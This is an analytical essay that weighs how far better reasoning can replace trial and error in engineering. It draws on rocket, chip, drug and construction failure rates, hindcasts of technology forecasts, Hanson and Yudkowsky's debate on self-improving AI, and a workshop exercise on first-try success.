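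Under this rule, each further improvement takes more testing than the last. With an exponent of 0.4, halving the failure rate takes 5.7 times the testing, and cutting it tenfold takes 316 times. This is probably in part because testing finds the common faults first. A fault that occurs once in 100 hours usually appears in the first week, while one that occurs once in 100,000 hours may not appear for years. The rule is only an observed pattern, and it holds only as long as somebody repairs the faults.

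A more capable designer could improve both K and α in Duane's formula. Fewer faults in the first version would mean a smaller K. With α at 0.4, starting with a tenth of the usual K would lower the failure rate as much as doing 316 times the testing. A designer who learned more from each failure would have a larger α. If α were 0.6 instead of 0.4, ten times the testing would cut the failure rate by 75% instead of 60%. We can't tell from Duane's data how far better thinking could move either number, but we can use the data to estimate how much testing a given improvement would be worth.

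Practice also explains only part of the gap in reliability between rockets and airliners. Jets have made about 998 million departures since 1959, with 645 fatal accidents. Rockets have made 7,390 attempts to reach orbit, with 403 failures. Jets have therefore flown about 135,000 times as often, and their cumulative rate of fatal accidents is about 84,000 times lower than the rockets' failure rate, although a failed launch and a fatal accident are different events. If Duane's rule applied across the two with an exponent of 0.4, the extra flights would lower the rate by a factor of only about 113. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the machines themselves. An airliner that loses an engine can usually land on the other one, but a rocket has to be so light that its builders can include few backups and only thin safety margins.

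### First flights of new rockets

The Space Review lists the first orbital attempts of 48 rocket families up to 2006. Of these, 25 succeeded, 2 partly succeeded and 21 failed, a failure rate of 44% at a time when only a few per cent of all launches failed.

*Analysis and Data* (2013), from the launch database firm Seradata, argued that brand-new rockets were failing less often on their first flights. Of the 12 such rockets that first flew in the 1990s, 8 failed on that flight, compared with 3 of the 10 that first flew from 2000 to 2013. Ten flights are too few to establish an improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Later data don't show the improvement either. *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, which Seradata published after the German rocket Spectrum crashed on its first flight in March 2025, gave the failure rate for first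 flights as 45%.

The next few flights go much better. The middle column below gives the failures for all 22 rockets in the 2013 list. The right-hand column includes only the 12 that had flown at least five times.

| Flight | All new rockets | Rockets with five flights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Second | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Third | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
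| Fourth | 2 of 13 (15%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Fifth | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

Most of the fall in failure rate with flight number must come from engineers fixing problems that early flights revealed, because the rockets that lasted (right-hand column) were just as likely as the full set to fail on their first flight. This comparison is needed because owners sometimes abandon a rocket after early failures, as happened with Conestoga, an American rocket that failed in 1995 and never flew again. If the bad rockets dropped out this way, the failure rate would fall with flight number even if no rocket improved.

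Experience with other rockets helps a great deal. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked at developers that already had at least five successful launches. Between 1980 and 2017, these developers' new rockets, and old ones with a major change such as a new engine, failed on 15 of 151 first and second flights, or about 1 in 10. Some of the difference from 45% is because modified rockets are easier than entirely new ones, but the rest suggests that knowledge gained on one design carries over to the next.

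The authors, one at NASA and one retired from it, also found that standard risk models understate early failures. These models add up the known ways parts fail, and they typically describe a mature rocket whose design errors have already been found. An average rocket can be ten times as likely to fail on its first flight as it will be once mature. In 2000, the FAA, which regulates American launches, proposed assuming a 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights and 10% for each of the next 15. The agency later replaced this proposal with a less rigid method.

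Cross and Vesely try to estimate how much careful work before launch reduces risk. For an imaginary two-stage rocket, they start from a 13.4% risk on the first flight. If the solid boosters and upper-stage engines have flown successfully on other rockets, the risk drops to 9.0%. They would count a perfect programme of checking, one that finds every hidden defect before launch, as ten flights, which would lower the risk to about 1.3%. This last step is close to what the argument from engineering success needs, because thought and ground tests replace flights. But the ten-flight credit is a judgement about what perfect checking would be worth, and they warn that new technology may fail in ways nobody has seen before.

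### New computer chips

A finished chip design can run in millions of devices with very few faults, but its first version usually needs changes. Every two years, the software company Siemens and the survey firm Wilson Research ask chip engineers whether the first chips made from their latest design were good enough to go into production, which is called first-silicon success. A chip that falls short usually works after one or more redesigns, called respins.

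For about twenty years, about 30% of chip projects succeeded the first time, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2022). The share was 24% in 2022, the lowest the surveys had recorded. It fell to 14% in the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), from Siemens' Verification Academy, and to 5% in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

The survey's method accounts for some of this. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says the survey began recruiting through a commercial sample provider in 2024 and warns against exact comparisons with earlier years. The fall from 24% to 14% is therefore uncertain, but the later fall to 5% is more reliable. The 2024 report describes recruiting from industry lists, so even the date of the change is a little unclear. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026)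 had 320 participants who worked on chips of this kind, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop that large. But many of them worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

The chips changed over this period too, so we can't conclude that chip engineers got worse at their jobs. Siemens' *Part 7* (2022) reports that 52% of projects in 2004 involved a chip with at least one built-in processor. By 2022, 74% did, and 15% of projects had eight or more. Engineers now also have to check security, safety and how software behaves on the chip, and a flaw in any of these can force a respin.

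### Drugs and large projects

Every drug that enters clinical trials is a new design, and its developers can't change the molecule partway through. *Clinical Development Success Rates for Investigational Drugs* (Hay et al., 2014) used data from 2003 to 2011 to estimate that 10.4% of drug programmes entering the first phase of human trials would end in US approval. It counted each disease that a drug was meant to treat as a separate programme. Later studies by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, gave 9.6% for 2006 to 2015 and 7.9% for 2011 to 2020. The success rate did not rise over these years, even though biologists learned a great deal.

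Drug developers also face a rising standard. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. One of its explanations is that old drugs stay on the market. A new pill for high blood pressure has to improve on good, cheap pills that already exist, so each success makes the next one harder. Bridge builders don't have this problem, because a new bridge doesn't need to outperform existing ones.

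The record of large construction projects concerns cost and time, and most of the structures do eventually work. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nine in ten cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. Overruns had not shrunk in seventy years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues thought that planners often gave low estimates on purpose to win approval, so the overruns are better evidence about incentives than about engineering skill.

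Flyvbjerg later assembled a database of more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Even within construction, projects that repeat the same work have a better record. Nuclear power stations cost on average 120% more than planned, and solar farms 1% more. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so its builders practise the main step thousands of times, while the builders of a large reactor may do many of the hardest steps only once.

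### Skill spent on harder designs

Chip engineers' success rate stayed near 30% for two decades while their chips became far more complicated. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) interprets this as a sign that methods for checking designs improved about as fast as the designs grew. Firms in Kremer's O-ring model likewise use extra skill to make more complex products.

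A rough calculation shows that engineers can become more reliable even while the rate of first-silicon success stays flat or falls. Suppose that serious faults occur independently and that a chip works the first time only if it has none. If a design has m serious faults on average, the chance of having none is e^(−m). A success rate of 30% then corresponds to an average of 1.2 faults per design, 14.4% to 1.9 and 5% to 3.0. The fall from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026 would mean that faults per design grew by about 55%. If chips became more than 55% more complicated in those two years, engineers were making fewer faults for a given amount of complexity. There is no agreed measure of a chip's complexity, so this remains a possibility.

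SemiWiki also reports from the same surveys that between 2014 and 2022 the number of design engineers grew by 50% and the number of verification engineers, who check the designs, by 144%. Some of the capacity to handle harder chips therefore came from extra labour. Chips can also be difficult for reasons other than size. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed respins because of faults in their analog circuits, which suggests that engineers' skill had not simply outgrown the old problems.

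Still, engineers' trade of reliability for complexity supports part of the argument from engineering success. A flat failure rate on ever harder projects means that engineers can build harder things than they used to, so it is not proof of stagnation. A more capable mind could likewise be expected to finish projects that people cannot.

Chip makers could raise their first-try success rate by designing simpler chips, but they would lose customers, and a respin, though costly, is usually affordable. They set their failure rate by choosing how ambitious a chip to attempt, and a superintelligence would face the same choice. If it could recover from failures, it might fail as often as today's chip makers, on projects far beyond them. If it had only one attempt, it would do well to choose a project comfortably within its abilities. A forecast that it would succeed the first time is therefore a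 forecast about a particular project, and the historical trend in success rates does not show which projects would be easy enough.

Airliner manufacturers made the opposite choice and put much of their added skill into safety and fuel economy. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as those of the 1960s, and the faster Concorde left service in 2003. That choice is one reason the airline record looks so much better than the others, and why it would be a mistake to treat it as typical of engineering.

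### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

By January 1986 the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. On the program's 25th flight, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died.

Twenty-four successful Shuttle flights provide little information about rare failures. If the chance of losing a Shuttle was p on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − p)^24. This is below 5% only when p is above about 12%, so at 95% confidence the record ruled out only loss rates above about 12% per flight. A Shuttle with a 5% risk of loss per flight would still have had a 29% chance of the same record.

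The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he found that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's management. Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The 24 flights were consistent with both estimates. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure with 95% confidence from flights alone.

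Other rockets were a better guide to the Shuttle's risk than its own record. Feynman cites a safety officer who studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fair for mature rockets and special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. The Shuttle depended on two solid-fuel boosters, so the risk from them was about double the risk from one.

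The Shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. That is about one loss in 68 flights, close to the engineers' estimate. Around the programme's end in 2011, NASA analysts used what they had since learned to put the risk of losing a Shuttle on each early flight at about 1 in 10. At that risk, the chance of 24 safe flights was 8%, so the early crews may have been lucky.

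The same arithmetic applies to Cross and Vesely's rocket estimates. They give an imaginary rocket a failure risk of about 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. Those ten flights alone rule out only risks above 26%. The much lower estimate comes mainly from how other rockets performed after their tenth flight, so it would be too optimistic for a design that differed from them in some important way.

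Counting only successes and failures also leaves out warnings. On several flights before Challenger, hot gas eroded the O-rings. Those flights were counted among the 24 successes in the flight record, although the erosion appeared repeatedly in inspection reports. Feynman objected that managers had treated the survival of damaged seals as proof of a safety margin, when the damage showed that the joint was not working as its designers expected.

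### Missing failures

Accident statistics can leave out major failures. In the deadliest airline accident of 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad on June 12, and only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Boeing left the crash out of its 2025 statistics because an international working group had not yet settled on a category for it when the summary came out. Boeing explains this in a note, but its table of crash rates still shows zero for the 787. Including the crash would raise Boeing's count of deaths on board that year from 67 to 308.

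The way a record defines failure can leave some failures uncounted. Jonathan's Space Pages has a separate category for launches that experts judged to be failures although something reached orbit, for example when a faulty upper stage leaves a satellite too low. A count of launches that reached orbit can therefore include some that failed. A rocket that explodes during a ground test may not count as a launch, as happened with a Falcon 9 in September 2016. Chip projects cancelled before manufacture never produce first silicon to report on, and the drug figures leave out every compound that its makers dropped before testing it in people.

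Survivorship bias arises when failures disappear and only successes remain to be counted. The medieval cathedrals that tourists visit today, for example, are mostly the ones that stood up or that somebody repaired. We know that the choir vaults at Beauvais in France fell in 1284, twelve years after the masons finished them, because the cathedral was famous, but hardly anyone recorded the collapse of a village barn.

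How missing failures distort the trend depends on when they happened. If most happened long ago, early engineers look better than they were, and the true improvement is larger than the surviving buildings suggest. This is probably true of masonry. If most are recent, because investigations are unfinished or companies keep quiet about cancelled products, the improvement looks larger than it is. Boeing's 787 figure makes the improvement look too large in this way, at least until the working group reaches a decision.

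## How accurate have extrapolations of technology trends been?

The obvious forecast from the airline safety record is that flying will keep getting safer at the same rate. Researchers test forecasts of this kind by hindcasting. They pick a year in the past, hide the later data, extend the trend from that year and compare the result with what happened. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to a finished record, because researchers can't adjust the curve to fit the hidden data.

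Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They measured progress by the cost of one unit after inflation and tested six rules for predicting it. The two best known are these:

- Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost falling by a constant percentage each year: cost = B × e^(−at), where t is the time in years.
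- Wright's law has the cost falling by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles: cost = B × x^(−w), where x is the number of units made so far.

The constants B, a and w differ between technologies. If w is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%. Wright's law has the same form as Duane's rule for failure rates, with units produced in place of hours of testing.

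Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals, so the two rules predicted nearly the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two rules usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

The near-tie between Wright's law and Moore's law doesn't help the argument from engineering success, because the two laws suggest different causes. Wright's law suggests that costs fall because people learn from making things, in which case a mind that thought faster but built nothing would gain little. Moore's law uses only the date, so it is compatible with any cause that keeps working over time, including better thinking. Production rose as time passed, so we can't tell from the cost records which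 cause made costs fall.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would be priced at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five. They also found that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. A forecaster would therefore learn more by checking how erratic a technology's past has been than by looking for a better rule.

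### How quickly the errors grow

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for the size of forecast errors. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock of typical size K. Each shock has a permanent effect because the next year's change starts from where the last one ended. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and assumes that this average will continue for another τ years.

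Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, the τ shocks still to come add up to a variance of K²τ. Second, the forecaster has probably misjudged the drift, because an average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. Extending the average for τ years multiplies that error by τ, and its variance by τ². The total variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this. With ten years of past data, it grows as follows. The last column uses K = 0.15, the value for solar panels.

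| Years ahead (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Misjudged drift (τ²/m) | Typical error | Typical error for solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0K | factor of 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5K | factor of 2.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | 11.0K | factor of 5.2 |

With ten years of past data, misjudged drift and future shocks contribute equally to the error of a ten-year forecast, but misjudged drift accounts for three-quarters of the variance in a thirty-year forecast. Having thirty years of data instead would cut the typical error of a thirty-year forecast from 11K to 7.7K. No amount of past data would bring it below 5.5K, because the future shocks can't be predicted from it.

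Solar panels have become about 10% cheaper each year. Thirty more years at that rate would cut the price to a twentieth of today's. If that forecast is off by up to a factor of five in either direction, the price could end up anywhere from about a quarter to about a hundredth of today's. The forecaster can be fairly confident that panels will get cheaper, but much less confident about how much.

Real errors are larger than the table suggests. The forecaster has to estimate K from the same short record, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 9/7 for ten years of data. Farmer and Lafond also made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the five latest yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, apparently because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. Once they allowed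 for this, their formula matched the errors well over the whole 20 years.

With both corrections, the typical error rises to roughly 7K at ten years and 17K at thirty. For solar panels, an error of 17K is a factor of about twelve. The thirty-year figure is itself an extrapolation, since the tests stopped at 20 years.

The choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose complete records showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive in the United States. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to drop. The remaining technologies still improved slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of the records were long enough to test this. Expert judgement was no more reliable for nuclear power. For several decades,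 experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

### Progress in jumps

A falling cost lets people afford more of something that already works. Reach depends more on what the best products can do, which improves less smoothly. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they found the level that only the top 1% of each year's products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the best such level so far. They counted a gain of more than about 26% from one year of data to the next as a substantial advance.

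M'Hamdi and Jeong closely examined 29 capabilities and found that 77.8% of the bursts of advance lasted a single year. Chance alone could produce this figure, since 78% of bursts would last only one year if advances came at random in 22% of years. The first year of a burst supplied an average of 79.3% of the gain over three years, but they started each three-year window with an advance, which raises that share.

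A forecasting test of 204 capabilities compared forecasts based only on the frontier's history with forecasts that also used twenty facts about the market, such as the mix of products and the competition between manufacturers. The extra facts did not improve the forecasts. Even when extrapolation gets a decade's total gain about right, it may be badly wrong about any one year.

### Forecasts of inventions

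Cost curves only cover products that somebody already sells. Forecasts of things that do not yet exist are closer to the claims people make about superintelligence. The best-known collection is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. On average, they judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same list and found that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

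About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright connects this success with steady trends that people could already see in 1967. This is good evidence for extrapolation where a strong trend exists, although it comes from one field and one pair of forecasters.

The top-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Nobody knew how to make a person hibernate, so there was no trend to extend. Nuclear excavation was technically possible, but the radioactive debris made it unwelcome. Its failure is weak evidence about what engineers could have built, because whether people use a technology also depends on whether they want it.

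Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive on time, but only about 45 did. That would make them more overconfident than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. The wording can be read in other ways, but Muehlhauser supports his reading by pointing to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener's stated odds for that list imply chances of up to 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

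Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts from many sources. They checked 310 forecasts, and a later extension covered 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Of nine attributes, only the forecasting method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate than longer-term ones, and numerical methods were more accurate than opinion. But experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods are best for predicting when.

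That distinction suits the argument from engineering success, which is about whether a mind could build something. It would be a reason to give expert judgement more weight than trend lines if it held up over long periods, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects that included population and the economy as well as technology. A forecast succeeded if its predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, which is six years either way for a 20-year forecast. By this measure, forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time (38 of 80), and forecasts from experts 16% (10 of 61).

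Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so their low score may reflect that report more than experts in general. The numerical forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. Mullins found no decline in success with longer horizons, but the margin for error grew in proportion to the horizon, so a forecast for 30 years ahead could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

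In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser reviews such studies and concludes that it is hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Few studies have a good baseline, so a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser is not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used for comparison.

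A forecaster's accuracy score can depend as much on the grader as on the forecasts. According to Hines, Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who relies heavily on exponential trends continuing, claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, gives him 7%. Kurzweil and Luu may not have graded the same predictions, but a gap that large suggests that loose wording leaves graders a lot of room for interpretation.

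### A trend that meets a limit

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs each second. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 million cycles a second in 1978, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, an average doubling time of 2.7 years. At that rate, processors would have passed 600 billion cycles a second by 2024. The fastest desktop processors on sale that year reached about 6 billion in short bursts.

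Clock speeds had risen because smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so engineers could switch them faster without producing more heat in the same area. By about 2005 they could hardly lower the voltage any further, because the transistors leaked too much current, and faster clocks would have overheated the chips. Clock speeds rose steadily up to 2004, so this limit could be found only by measuring heat and leakage. Chips continued to improve because engineers could still fit more transistors on them and used these to run several processors side by side. A technology can therefore keep improving after one measure of it reaches a limit.

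Forecasters who expect a technology's growth to reach a limit often misjudge where that limit is. They commonly assume an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that the standard ways of fitting such curves tend to put the ceiling too low, sometimes even when 30% of the growth has happened. Early in the curve, a wide range of ceilings fit the data almost equally well.

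Wagenvoort also assembled 120 histories of how technologies spread, and used their common shape to make forecasts with more realistic ranges. The middle forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. But the 90% range runs from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. These curves describe how much of a technology people use. Limits on how well a technology can perform may be easier to find, because physics sometimes sets them.

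### One curve through several technologies

Long exponential trends often span a series of technologies. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law, and the similar growth in hard-drive capacity, as a sum of S-curves. A new technique starts to improve quickly as an older one levels off, and together they produce a fairly smooth line, but only if the new technique arrives in time.

A single change of technique can make costs fall much faster than their earlier trend implied, as happened with DNA sequencing. In the year after October 2007, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million to about $340,000 as laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, DNA sequencing had the largest K, at 0.83, so a typical yearly shock moved its cost above or below the trend by a factor of more than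 two.

Extrapolating the record for the fastest human journey would have given a forecast that was far too high. In October 1947, Chuck Yeager flew a rocket plane at about 1,100 kilometres an hour. In April 1961, Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth at about 27,000. If the record had kept multiplying at that rate, people would have been travelling faster than light within about another 45 years. The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour in 1969, and the record has hardly changed since, because nobody has built a faster kind of vehicle for people.

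A superintelligence might find the next technology sooner than people would, if one exists. The trend curve is poor evidence that one does, because each earlier part of the curve came from a different invention, and extending it assumes another invention that nobody has described.

### Choosing which trend to extend

Nagy and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting costs. One, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that they left it out of their final comparison. Cumulative production had risen along with time, so the data gave little information about how much each contributed, and a small mistake in estimating their separate effects led to large errors later. A good fit to the past is therefore a weak reason to choose one rule over another.

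In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection largely of blog posts from late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He argues that sets of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but that these bursts usually run out. He counts at most three in all of history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

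Hanson's closest real example of UberTool is the team led by Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers improve the tools themselves. In 1968 his team showed an audience of a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood much of what later made offices more productive, and it had a long head start. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

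Yudkowsky chooses different precedents. In reply to Hanson, he suggests that a project like UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, then says even this list is wrong because farming "sets too low a standard". He puts the most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not, since the team's software left its members with the same brains.

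Both accounts fit the past, and hindcasting can't decide between them because three or four revolutions leave no later cases on which to test a forecast. Farmer and Lafond's formula illustrates the problem, although they intended it for yearly costs. Its factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) grows without limit as m, the number of observations, falls towards three, so with only three observations the formula puts no bound on the expected error. The accounts disagree about where improvements in AI would come from. Engelbart's team is a good precedent if improving an AI takes a great many small contributions from all over the economy, but a poor one if a single project can make most of the improvements itself.

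Anyone who extends the record of engineering success also has to choose which trend to extend. Airliners became steadily safer, but drug developers' success rate did not rise. A forecast based on airliners would be much more optimistic than one based on drugs, and we cannot tell from the trends alone which of them a superintelligence's projects would resemble.

### What a point on the line means

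A forecaster can predict a measure correctly and still not know what the result will mean in practice. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Someone can plot perplexity as a straight line and extend it, but nobody can work out in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill without running the model. Nobody knows which point on the graph corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone, either. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore don't try to predict when such an AI will arrive by extending lines, which they consider a hard call, and make only a few forecasts that they consider easy.

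Tests of cost trends mostly avoid this problem, because a price is close to what people want to know. Anybody with an electricity bill understands what power at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would mean. An engineer who wants to know whether a reactor will work can't interpret a score on an intelligence test as easily.

The same caution seems to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about what a more capable intelligence could build. If nobody can predict how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess, it is hard to see how anyone could predict what level of intelligence is enough to build a molecular factory, or whether any level is enough to build one without failed attempts.

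People who forecast what a far more capable intelligence could build would probably answer that they do not derive these claims from a trend line. In the 1970s, nobody knew how much computing power it would take to beat the world chess champion, but someone could sensibly have predicted that enough computing power would do it. Similarly, they would say, a forecast about a mind far beyond the human level does not require knowing the level at which each ability appears, because such a mind would be past all of those levels.

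This answer works well for the claim that a sufficiently capable mind would be a better engineer than any person, but less well for claims about a particular machine and a particular number of trials. To conclude that a superintelligence could build a molecular factory at the first attempt, we would have to know that some level of capability is enough to do so. That depends on how the molecules behave and how much of their behaviour anyone can calculate beforehand.

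## Can better thinking replace trial and error?

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise that tests how much people can work out before a first attempt. The organiser rolls a metal ball down a toy car track and off a table, and participants must say where to put a cup on the floor to catch it. They may measure anything, throw the ball and roll it part of the way, but they get only one full run. The organiser meant the exercise as a metaphor for building advanced AI.

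Let h be the height the ball drops on the track and H the height of the table. In the textbook solution, which ignores friction, the ball should land 2√(hH) from the table's edge. But a solid ball that rolls puts two-sevenths of its energy into spinning, which cuts the distance to about 1.69√(hH). If h is 50 cm and H is 80 cm, the two answers, 126 cm and 107 cm, differ by more than the width of a cup.

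The account is based on real sessions and follows two participants. Alison remembered to account for the ball's spin and checked her arithmetic, but still missed the cup. She had seen the track bend when the organiser poked it, but she guessed the effect was small and left it out because it looked too hard to calculate. If bending took a tenth of the ball's remaining energy, the ball in the example would land between 5 and 6 cm short, enough to miss an 8 cm cup.

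Robert filmed the ball falling and found that the frames matched the textbook prediction. Then he filmed a run that stopped at the end of the track, and worked out the final speed from how far the ball moved between frames. The speed he measured already included the effect of the bending, so he no longer needed to understand it. His ball landed in the cup and knocked it over, which counted.

The organiser estimates that about 5 to 15% of attempts succeed, half of them by luck. One participant did the simplest possible calculation, dropped a factor of two by mistake, and happened to get the right answer for that day's track. Only about four groups measured the speed from video, and about half of them succeeded. One that failed had averaged the video speed with the speed from the energy calculation, as a compromise between two members. Because the ball lands in the same spot every time, a group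 that measures well needs little luck.

With two successes in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 93%. The figures are also informal, and the groups that thought of filming may have been more careful in other ways. Nobody compared participants by ability, so we can't tell how a much better thinker would do. Still, the failures illustrate how sound reasoning can go wrong. Alison's calculation relied on a false belief about the track, and checking the arithmetic would not have exposed it.

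One reader objected that filming a run to the end of the track feels like cheating, since the rules discourage anything close to a full run. The reader asked whether anyone could succeed without it, and the organiser answered that it seemed much harder. Robert's success therefore supports only part of the argument from engineering success. He worked out from the equations that he needed only one number from the track, so he could test one part instead of the whole system, but he still needed that test.

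### When trials are expensive

Engineers already rely more on thought when trials are harder to run. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares software with space probes. A software engineer can change a program in minutes, so it makes sense to release something that half works and fix whatever breaks. Nobody can do that with a probe on its way to Saturn, so its builders spend years getting it right. They also fit it with general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth, so they can try new experiments without building another spacecraft.

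The James Webb Space Telescope, for example, unfolded correctly at the first attempt after its launch in 2021, although NASA counted 344 items on it that had no backup. By the product rule, each item had to work about 99.97% of the time for even a 90% chance of success. But the engineers had already unfolded the sunshield on the ground and found tears in it, and a shaking test had loosened some of its fasteners. They used Robert's method on a far larger budget, replacing a trial in space with many trials on Earth.

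In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, killing tens of thousands of people, without ever having tested one in a full nuclear explosion. The bomb's designers relied on experiments as well as calculation. In *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, Carr (2020), a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, calls the outcome a mathematical certainty. He writes that the laboratory's scientists had tested every component, and that laboratory experiments on the nuclear reaction gave them their final confirmation. They also had no uranium to spare for a test, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*. A single success would be unsurprising even if the true chance had been 80%, so the claim of certainty has to be based on the experiments.

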